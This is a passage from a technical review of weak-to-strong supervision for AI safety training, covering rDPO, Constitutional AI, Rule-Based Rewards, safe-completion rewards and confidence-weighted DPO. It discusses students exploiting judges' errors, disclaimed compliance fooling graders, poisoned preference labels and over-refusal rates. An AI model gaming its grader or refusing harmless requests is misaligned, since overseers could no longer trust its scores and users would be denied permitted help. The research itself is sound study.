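$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

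The terms in $B$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $A$, the loss that correct rankings would have given. This correction requires more data because the paper's bound on the student's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 when a fifth of the pairs are reversed and 5 when two fifths are.

A judge fooled by disclaimers makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose it reverses every pair that contains disclaimed compliance, that these pairs are 20% of the data, and that it ranks the rest correctly. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 then matches the average error rate but is wrong for every pair. rDPO's correction strengthens the effect of the reversed pairs, because it adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to ordinary DPO's push toward whichever answer the judge preferred. At the start of training, this raises the push toward disclaimed compliance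 from 0.5 to 0.83. In ordinary DPO, the push fades as the student learns the wrong order, but in rDPO it never falls below 0.33.

Experiments with patterned errors show a similar problem. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated rankings in which the chance of a reversal depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.591 radians for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels. With random reversals, it was 0.383 for both. So rDPO didn't correct the direction in either case, but it reduced the overall error by bringing the strength of the preferences closer to the truth.

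In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the reversed pairs favored shorter answers, as they might with a judge that favors curt refusals. When at least 20% of the pairs were reversed, Dr. DPO, another noise-robust method, did worse than ordinary DPO.

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a better match because it estimates a separate chance of reversal for each pair. It bases the estimate on the answers' lengths, how improbable they are under the student model, and how strongly the student prefers one to the other. If the estimated chance exceeds one half, training pushes toward the answer the judge rejected. A trainer could add a feature for whether an answer contains an apology or disclaimer, though Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

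Even with such a feature, if a judge nearly always ranks the answer with a disclaimer higher, its rankings can't show whether disclaimers mislead it or improve the answers. To tell which, the method would have to rely on the student's own ability to recognize harmful answers, or on a few pairs that someone had checked carefully.

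## What does a reward for degrees of safety and helpfulness change?

A DPO dataset stays fixed while the student changes, so after some training its pairs may contain answers that the student would no longer write. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores answers that the student has just written. This keeps the feedback current but also lets the student exploit the judge's mistakes.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the student write several answers to the same request, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the student learns nothing from them. Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers per request. On harmful requests, the Llama student learned nothing from 92% of the groups when the judge could score only 0 or 1, compared with 70% to 75% when the judge gave a probability.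 In the remaining groups, scores varied much more under the 0-or-1 reward (a standard deviation of 0.41 against 0.06), so the student received rare but large corrections.

However, a probability measures how sure the judge is, not how bad the answer is. A judge can be certain about a trivial violation and unsure about a deadly one. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five levels, so their comparison doesn't show whether scoring the degree of harm would help.

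### From principles to small questions

An early attempt to replace human harmlessness labels with a model's judgment came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns from the rewritten answers by SFT.
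2. The resulting student writes two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model estimates which one better fits a principle. These estimates train a preference model, which scores the student's new answers during reinforcement learning.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Critiques helped small models write better revisions, while large models did about as well without them.

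The feedback model's confidence also affected the student. A preference model that exactly fits a label of probability $p$ learns a score gap of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

between the two answers. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it was nearly always certain, and a label of 99% produces a gap of 4.6. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at 0.41. Without the limit, the student learned to write more extreme answers.

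Crowdworkers found the final models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The new models almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which earlier crowdworkers had rewarded. The comparison somewhat favored the new models, because the new crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained objection over an equally harmless evasion. With too much training, the new models became harsh or added stock comfort to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

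A principle like "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the decision to the judge. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides the decision into true-or-false statements called propositions. A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true of an answer. The standard for a good answer depends on whether the policy calls for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. Soft refusals, for users who talk about harming themselves, combine sympathy with a refusal to describe methods.

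| Feature of the answer | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it can't comply | Required | Desired | – |
| Addresses part of the request | – | Required | – |
| Fully answers the request | Unacceptable | – | Desired |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must not | – | – |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | – |
| Criticizes the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | – |

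A dash means that the feature doesn't determine how the rules class the answer. The total reward adds the propositions to the score from an ordinary helpfulness model:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on $\phi_i(x,y)$. Most of the $\phi_i$ give the probability that proposition $i$ is true, and a few combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal". A large model wrote four answers of known quality to each request, and the researchers fitted the weights so that better answers scored higher.

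In a human evaluation, 97.3% of this student's answers contained nothing unsafe, and it answered 97.0% of the harmless requests. A student trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The student trained with the rules was therefore slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests.

The human ratings had caused a worse problem. The first student trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because too few of the rated examples marked a refusal as wrong. Mu and colleagues had to add such examples before making the comparison. A grader that scores new answers can penalize any unnecessary refusal the student writes, without needing an example in advance.

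### Replacing the grader with a smaller one

Mu and colleagues also trained a medium-sized student with graders of four sizes, two of them smaller than the student. In the table, a ranking error is a case where a flawed answer received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, compliance |
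|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium (same size as the student) | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The students' safety stayed about the same with every grader, but smaller graders caused more over-refusal. The graders' ranking errors may be the reason. Small graders could usually pick out a good refusal but often failed to pick out a good answer to a harmless request.

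These results do not show that small graders recognize harm well. The extra-small grader was right about whether an answer contained disallowed content 7% of the time and the small one 93%, as would be expected if one nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. The student probably stayed safe because it had already learned to refuse from a large model's answers. The fitted weights could also discount or reverse unreliable verdicts, and the helpfulness model was large in every run. This is still the closest of these experiments to a weak-to-strong test, because only the grader's size changed.

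### Teaching the policy itself

In Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards, the policy shapes the scores but is never given to the student. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the student the policy text directly. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. The trainers remove the policy from the prompt, discard poor examples and train the student on the remaining reasoning and answers. The student learns to recall and apply the policy without having it in the prompt. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a reward model with access to the policy scores the student's new answers.

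OpenAI's o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also a more capable reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The method is attractive for weak supervision because someone could write a clear policy without being able to label every answer correctly. However, the student then has to interpret the policy on its own, and the reward model's errors can still distort what it learns.

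### Safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues kept this first stage but added safe completions as a third option alongside complying and refusing. A judge with access to the policy removes unsafe examples before SFT.

In reinforcement learning, two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high because the answer does what the user asked, or because it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

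The table applies the formula to the question about stealing keyless cars, with invented scores, and compares the product with a simple sum.

| Answer | $s$ | $h$ | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Safe completion | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
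| Theft instructions after an apology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The theft instructions would score almost as well as the hard refusal under a sum, but the product gives them zero, however helpful they are. The hard refusal, which was the ideal answer for many requests under Rule-Based Rewards, now gets little reward. The product can still favor some violations. The slightly too detailed answer scores higher than the refusal with alternatives, and it would also score higher than the safe completion if the safe completion's helpfulness were below 0.54.

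Yuan and colleagues compared two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3, trained with refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. Automated graders scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers.

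| Type of request | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use (unclear intent) | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is partly due to the scale, which scores a hard refusal 1, safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model that adds suggestions to its refusals therefore gains a point or two. The gain in safety on dual-use requests is stronger evidence, because the training taught the model to withhold dangerous details even when the user's intent looked harmless. GPT-5 withheld the numbers when asked the fireworks question that o3 had fully answered, but it pointed to safety standards and offered a checklist of questions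 for the supplier.

Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same trend.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These results make it less likely that the safe-completion model had merely learned to score well with OpenAI's graders, although reviewers without specialist knowledge could also miss dangerous details.

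The prompts with different intents also concerned different tasks. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) includes benign, dual-use and malicious versions of roughly the same task, which makes it a cleaner test of how the amount of help changes with intent.

### Later rewards and partial answers

Newer methods don't always reward partial help. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, trained small reasoning models to start by analyzing the risks of a request, with more analysis for more complex requests. The reward is

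$$A = R(\text{safety reasoning}) + G(\text{final answer})$$

where $R$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $G$ is −1 or 1. The judge for $R$ largely counts sentences. It expects two to four for a simple request and more than eight for a complex one.

Only the reasoning score has a middle value. For a harmful request, the judge of the final answer labels a response safe if it refuses and unsafe if it gives any related content without a refusal. A safe completion about protecting keyless cars would therefore count as unsafe if the data listed the question as harmful. If the data listed the question as benign, a partial answer would count as unhelpful, just like a refusal. Disclaimed compliance with a harmful request fits neither the safe nor the unsafe definition, because it states a refusal and then provides the content.

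The method made models much harder to manipulate. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 62.3% to 7.4%. The model also answered fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 99.2% to 90.4%. Many of the training prompts came from the same project as WildJailbreak, so the drop in attack success may overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar attacks. In an ablation with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, attack success fell to 22.3% with only the reward for the final answer and to 15.8% with both rewards.

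*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a more graded successor that adds four scores: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the whole response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer gives constructive advice. For each harmful prompt, a language model writes guidelines listing dangerous content to look for and safe advice that would help. A different, powerful model uses these guidelines to score the student. Sun and colleagues report better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods on models of up to 671 billion parameters.

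The size of each step in a graded reward also matters. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the student model as its own judge and gives −1 for an unsafe answer, 1.25 for a basic safe one and 2.5 for a safe and friendly one. A student that tries friendlier, more informative answers scores higher on average than one that gives basic safe answers, as long as the judge flags fewer than 36% of its attempts:

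$$2.5(1-p) - p > 1.25 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 0.36$$

where $p$ is the share it flags. A larger penalty for unsafe answers would make the student more cautious.

Some training methods are designed to give no credit for partial help. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents that use tools, and uses a judge to check that they reject harmful tasks outright, without carrying out any supposedly safe part. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) gives a refusal 1 if it includes any reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, so it needs no judge of refusal quality. Even a very weak supervisor could apply that rule, but the rule would reward a bad reason as much as a good one.

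### How weak was the supervision?

| Method | Judge | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Model of the same general kind as the student | 16 principles and human ratings of helpfulness |
| Rule-Based Rewards, main test | Same size as the student | Detailed policy and 518 hand-labeled answers |
| Rule-Based Rewards, grader test | From much smaller to much larger than the student | The same, plus a large helpfulness model and a large model's answers for SFT |
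| Deliberative alignment and safe-completion training | Reward models that apply OpenAI's policy | A reasoning model that reads the policy and writes examples |
| RAPO | The student's own starting model | Prompts already sorted into harmful and benign |
| SAVeR² | A powerful language model | Guidelines for each prompt |

Good results from a capable grader applying a written policy show that a student can learn the policy from good supervision, but they don't test weak-to-strong learning. RAPO comes closer to testing this because a model with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters supervises a copy of itself, but the judge never has to decide whether a request is harmful. A weak supervisor in real use would also have to make that decision, and would get it wrong most often on dual-use requests.

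### When the grader can't recognize dangerous detail

Safe-completion training depends on the grader distinguishing general information from details that would help someone do harm. Suppose it can't, and gives both the same safety score $s$. A refusal with alternatives still gets a safety score of 1. Write $h_r$, $h_g$ and $h_d$ for the helpfulness of the refusal, the general information and the harmful details. The rewards are then

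$$h_r, \qquad s\,h_g, \qquad s\,h_d$$

Harmful details usually fulfill the request more completely, so $h_d$ is larger than $h_g$, and the general answer can never earn the highest reward. With $h_r = 0.5$, $h_g = 0.7$ and $h_d = 1$, the harmful details earn the highest reward if $s$ is above 0.5, so a lenient grader trains the student to give them. If $s$ is below 0.5, the refusal earns the highest reward, so a strict grader trains the student to refuse.

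For the safe completion to win, the grader has to separate the two kinds of content by enough to outweigh the difference in helpfulness:

$$\frac{s_d}{s_g} < \frac{h_g}{h_d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_g > \frac{h_r}{h_g}$$

where $s_g$ and $s_d$ are the safety scores of the general information and the harmful details. In the example, the general answer needs a safety score above 0.71, and the harmful details must score less than 70% of whatever it gets.

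A reward for safety alone would do less damage here, because the same grader would score the general and the detailed answer equally. The student is rewarded for adding the dangerous part only when helpfulness is also scored. None of these studies tested safe-completion training with a grader this weak, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding helpfulness only on benign and general prompts. With this extra reward, their Llama students won 59% and 53% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary instructions, up from 23% and 34%. Attacks from HarmBench succeeded 1.7% and 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% and 15.3% without the extra reward. But the method requires someone to sort the prompts correctly beforehand, and it doesn't reward the student for offering safe partial help on harmful prompts.

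The guidelines in SAVeR² suggest another approach, which is to give a weak grader a list of dangerous details to check an answer against. The grader may find this easier than judging the danger unaided, but a person or model that knows which details are dangerous would still have to supply the list.

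## Which training choices pass on fewer of the supervisor's errors?

The training methods described so far were tested with different supervisors, students and requests, so their results don't show which method passes on the fewest errors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* by keeping the same two models and changing only how they trained them.

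### Imitation and reinforcement learning side by side

The supervisor was Llama 3.2 3B and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and 15,000 from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and split each set into three equal parts.

1. The supervisor learned from human preferences on one part, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning (RL) against a reward model fitted to the preferences.
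2. It then picked the better answer in each pair of another part.
3. The student learned from these picks, either by SFT on the chosen answers or by RL against a reward model fitted to the picks.
4. Both models took a test on the remaining part, which had human labels.

The supervisor therefore only selected answers and never wrote any. The student didn't write any in the test either. Its score for a pair depended on how likely it found the two given answers:

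$$C(x) = \sigma\big(\ell(y_w \mid x) - \ell(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. A score below 0.5 is an error. Osooli and colleagues call an error confident if the score is below 0.25, which means $\ell$ is more than $\log 3$ higher for the worse answer. A typical token of the worse answer is then more than three times as likely as one of the better answer. They call the supervisor unsure if its own score is between 0.25 and 0.75. "Blind-spot deception" is the share of the student's errors that are confident and occur where the supervisor was unsure.

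The table gives this share for all eight settings, along with the share of errors where both models were confidently wrong. The second share is a broader measure in the paper minus blind-spot deception.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Student confidently wrong, supervisor unsure | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.019 | 0.026 |
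| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.457 | 0.029 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.073 | 0.227 |

With the same dataset and supervisor, the RL student always had more blind-spot deception than the SFT student. The supervisor's training method had no consistent effect. For RL students, replacing an SFT supervisor with an RL one raised their blind-spot deception from 0.019 to 0.457 on PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it from 0.162 to 0.073 on HH-RLHF.

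Errors that both models made confidently are the more obvious candidates for copying, and SFT has no clear advantage on these. On HH-RLHF, the RL student shared fewer such errors with its supervisor than the SFT student did when the supervisor was an SFT model, but far more when it was an RL model. An unsure supervisor can also pass on errors, because it still has to pick an answer, and the student may turn a slight mistaken preference into a strong one.

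SFT may also look good here for a reason unrelated to safety. An SFT student trains only on the chosen answers, so nothing directly lowers the probability of the other answers, and its scores may stay near 0.5. Across the eight settings, blind-spot deception was most closely related to how widely the student's scores varied (a rank correlation of 0.93). Part of this correlation follows from the definition, which counts an error only if its score is far from 0.5.

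The paper's counts imply that every student was wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 pairs, which is about as good as guessing. Blind-spot deception is a share of a student's errors, so it can rise even when the student improves. If a student corrected only its hesitant mistakes and so halved its total, that share would double. The results cover eight settings from one model family, and Osooli and colleagues call them exploratory. The test also gives little evidence about what the students would write. As likelihood displacement shows, a model can favor the right answer in a pair while a harmful answer outside the pair becomes more likely.

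The term "deception" comes from *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which studied reward modeling and preference optimization under weak supervision when two aims conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The concern is that a student will behave well in areas its supervisor understands and badly in areas it doesn't, for instance by sacrificing harmlessness for helpfulness. Yang and colleagues proposed training through an intermediate-size model as a partial remedy. Neither study's use of "deception" requires that the student intends to mislead anyone, so the term would also cover a student that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of request.

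### Trusting the student more

The confidence loss, which reinforces a student's own predictions, can help classifiers trained on weak labels, but it is much less reliable when the student writes text. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on both kinds of task with the same five small supervisors. In the classification task, Qwen-7B judged whether answers to science questions were correct, and the confidence loss raised its PGR with every supervisor. In the writing task, Llama 2 7B extracted details, such as the time of a meeting, from requests to a home assistant and wrote them in a fixed format. There the confidence loss lowered PGR with four of the five supervisors, in one case to −0.25, although results varied a lot between runs.

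General chat gave a similar result. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a Qwen2.5 7B student trained with the confidence loss had an average win rate of 25.3% on two benchmarks, down from 35.2% before this training. A likely reason is that the student's choice of the next token is often a matter of phrasing, unlike its choice of a label, which is a complete judgment. Rewarding confidence in every token may therefore strengthen the student's writing habits more than its judgment.

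A more selective approach is to trust the student only on questions it can probably answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had the student answer questions from another dataset that had correct labels, then trained it to predict whether it would be right. On a new question, the student trained on its own answer if the predicted chance of being right was above 80%. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

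With GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student, this raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on science questions, from 0.04 to 0.15 on yes-or-no reading questions and from 0.21 to 0.35 on common-sense questions. With a stronger supervisor, leaving out the selection step lowered PGR from 0.71 to 0.63 on the science questions but from 0.45 to 0.21 on the common-sense ones.

These questions all have a correct answer that the student could have learned from its original training text, but whether a chemistry question is too dangerous to answer depends partly on the developer's policy. A student with confident predictions of its own could fail to learn that policy from the supervisor on the requests where it most needs to. Lang and colleagues also tested only two-label tasks, so it is unclear how a student would predict whether an answer it had written was the right kind of refusal.

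### Passing on the supervisor's doubts

Another approach is to include the supervisor's confidence in the student's training data. Ordinary SFT treats every token of a written response as certain, so if a supervisor gave an apology a probability of 55% and an answer 45%, the student trains only on the apology.

Cui and colleagues gave the student these probabilities in the home-assistant task. The supervisors and the student split words into tokens differently, so they multiplied a supervisor's token probabilities to get its probability for a whole word. They then divided that probability among the student's tokens for the same word, with lower probabilities for tokens the student was less confident about. With five supervisors, PGR was −0.15 when the student treated each token as certain and 0.45 when it used the supervisors' probabilities for the chosen tokens. It rose to 0.67 when the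 remaining probability was also spread over other tokens in proportion to the student's own predictions. This is one of the largest gains in any of these writing experiments, and it doesn't require a better supervisor.

The same idea works for ranked pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model to rank answers on 30% of a dataset with human labels, then used it to rank the other 70%. The student trained on those rankings with DPO, but the loss for each pair had a weight of

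$$w = 2p - 1$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that the answer it chose is better. A judge that is 50% sure has no influence, one that is 75% sure has half the full weight, and one that is 95% sure has nine tenths. This makes sense if the probabilities are accurate. A label that is right with probability $p$ pushes the student in the right direction $p$ of the time and in the wrong direction $1-p$ of the time, so its average useful push is proportional to $p - (1-p)$, which is the weight.

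This is the remedy tested most directly on harmlessness. A separate reward model compared each DPO student's answers to harmlessness prompts with the same model's answers after SFT alone. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the DPO student won, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Labels used for DPO | OPT-1.3B, judged by OPT-125M | Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on all pairs | 69.2 | 65.7 |
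| Weak labels with equal weight | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Only the 30% of weak labels with the highest confidence | 72.3 | 70.6 |
| All weak labels, weighted by confidence | 72.9 | 72.0 |

The judges agreed with human labels on only 65% to 69% of the harmlessness pairs, yet their weighted labels produced higher scores than human labels did. The human labels may also be noisy, and the weighting gives little influence to nearly tied pairs. But the grader was also a model trained to rank answers, and it may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the small judge. GPT-4 also graded some of the students, but on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Most results come from a single run, and the paper reports both 61.3% and 73.3% for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

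Weighting the judge's choices by its confidence reduces the effect of its hesitant mistakes but amplifies its confident ones. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to tie balloons to a neighbor's dog to make it float away. People preferred a reply in which the assistant said it was bad at such things. The judge preferred one that advised the user to get proper training first, and its choice got a weight of 0.91.

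Suppose a judge is wrong about every pair that contains disclaimed compliance, that these pairs make up 20% of the data, and that it is 95% sure of each. Suppose it ranks the other pairs correctly but is only 75% sure. The wrong pairs then carry

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.31$$

of the total weight, up from 0.2 without weighting. For this remedy to help with refusals, the judge has to be less sure when it is wrong, and a trainer can check that on a small set of pairs with trusted labels.

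Afzali and colleagues tested a related problem by adding poisoned labels to the judge's training data. These labels marked the harmful answer as the better one. As the poisoning ratio rose from 5% to 20%, the student's score on harmless behavior fell less with weighting (from 69.3% to 65.1%) than with an earlier method that doesn't use weights (from 70.1% to 62.2%).

The judge's training data also affected how the student balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the share of training pairs about helpfulness from half to four fifths raised the student's helpfulness score by 3.5 points and lowered its harmlessness score by 4.4. A weak supervisor trained more on one aim than the other can therefore shift a refusal policy without making any single obvious mistake.

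A larger problem appeared when the student wrote new answers during training and the judge had to rank them. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the student scored only 55.1% with confidence weighting, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model did the ranking. Both the judge and the reward model had about half a billion parameters, so the judge's size can't explain the gap. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's training on a fixed set of answers that differed from the student's.

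### Combining weak models

If several supervisors make different mistakes, a student can learn from what they have in common. The simplest version trains the student on each supervisor's label and averages the losses. Cui and colleagues tried a Bayesian alternative in which the student gives a positive number $\alpha_k$, its evidence, for each possible label $k$. The loss for a label $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k$$

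where $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence for all labels, so $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ is the student's probability for label $k$. An extra term shrinks the evidence for labels that the supervision contradicts. Two equally strong opinions and a complete lack of information both give probabilities of 50%, but the total evidence can tell them apart.

| Supervision | PGR, science labels | PGR, home-assistant text |
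|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian loss | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Each figure is the better of two results, one with the confidence loss and one without. On the written task, most of the gain came from using several supervisors rather than one. The two ways of combining them differed by less than the variation between runs.

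In a third way of combining the supervisors, each wrote several answers, and together they chose one by adding up their scores. PGR was 0.43 with three supervisors but fell to 0.04 with five, because one of the added supervisors scored answers badly. When that model wrote answers but did not score them, PGR rose to 0.45. A jury that selects refusals for training could fail in the same way if one member has strong, mistaken preferences.

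The home-assistant task also suits this approach unusually well because each request has one correct set of details and the supervisors' outputs differed a lot. Safety judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them would probably help less.

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses several weak models to provide good and bad examples, and the student learns from the contrast between them. According to Osooli and colleagues, this improves alignment but requires generating and evaluating several candidate answers for every example.

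*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* gets a contrast from a single weak model by comparing it before and after its alignment training. As the weak model writes, it chooses the token with the highest value of

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the contrast counts. At $\alpha = 1$ the contrast disappears. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability are excluded, which prevents nonsense from winning because the earlier model found it even less likely. The student learns these texts by SFT. It then trains with DPO on pairs that rank each text above an answer of its own.

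The table gives average win rates from two benchmarks of general instructions, with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor from the same family as each student.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on text from the supervisor before alignment | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on text from the aligned supervisor | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by the supervisor | 43.5 | 32.6 |
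| SFT on contrastive text | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on contrastive text, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

GPT-4 judged the answers, and the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 judged them instead and when human raters judged a tenth of the data. The results suggest that a weak model is more useful for ranking answers than for writing them in the ordinary way. But contrastive text did better than either, so results can also depend on how the weak model writes.

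For refusals, the method could backfire, because it strengthens whatever alignment training changed, including mistakes. Say that before alignment, the supervisor would open its reply to a harmless question with "Here" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, and that alignment changed these to 50% and 40%. The aligned model still prefers to answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token's new weight is its later probability divided by the square root of its earlier one:

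$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.7}} = 0.60, \qquad \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.2}} = 0.89$$

"Sorry" is now the top choice, so the student trains on a refusal that the supervisor would usually not have given, and a slight tendency to over-refuse becomes a consistent one.

These remedies have had very different kinds of test, and most of the evidence doesn't concern safety.

| Remedy | Task | Tested on harmlessness? | Graded by |
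|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by confidence | Written chat answers and summaries | Yes | Reward models, with GPT-4 as a further check |
| Several supervisors | Science labels, home-assistant text | No | Correct answers |
| Contrast between weak models | Written answers to general instructions | No | GPT-4, GPT-5 and some human raters |
| Selective use of weak labels | Questions with two possible labels | No | Correct labels |

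### A matched experiment

None of these studies compares written answers, selected answers, ranked pairs and scores under the same conditions. Such an experiment would need one weak judge, one student and one set of harmful, harmless and dual-use requests. The judge would also need to be able to write, because it would supply the answers in one version of the training.

With 5,000 requests and eight answers to each, every version can use exactly 40,000 of the judge's scores:

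| Supervision | How the judge is used | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | It writes eight answers per request and keeps the one it scores highest | 5,000 answers, with SFT |
| Selected answers | It scores eight answers by the untrained student and keeps the highest | 5,000 answers, with SFT |
| Ranked pairs | It scores the same eight answers and pairs the highest with the lowest | 5,000 pairs, with DPO |
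| Scores | It scores eight new answers per request as the student trains | 40,000 scored answers, with RL |

Selection and ranking would then use the same scores for the same answers, so any difference between those students would come from the training method and the use of rejected answers. Comparing students trained on written answers with students trained on selected ones would show how much copying a weak writer harms the student. Some requests would produce eight nearly identical refusals, which make poor pairs for DPO. A researcher who drops those requests would have to drop them from every version so that all the students still learn from the same requests.

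It is hard to give SFT and RL both equal data and equal computation, because one pass over 5,000 answers with SFT takes far less computation than generating and learning from 40,000 answers with RL. Extra SFT passes would make the computation equal, but long training also makes students copy more of their supervisor's mistakes. It would be better to save each student at several points and compare them twice, once after a single pass through the requests and once after equal computation, including the computation used for sampling and judging.

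Each version also needs two controls. In one, a trusted judge replaces the weak one, which gives a separate ceiling for each training method. In the other, the trusted judge's scores contain random errors, about as large and as frequent as the weak judge's. If the student does much worse with the weak judge than with random errors, the pattern of the weak judge's errors matters, not just their number. Four kinds of supervision, three judges and three random seeds make 36 training runs.

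People would then label a sample of each student's answers to new requests, using categories such as hard refusal, safe completion and disclaimed compliance. For a given kind of mistake, the amount passed on is

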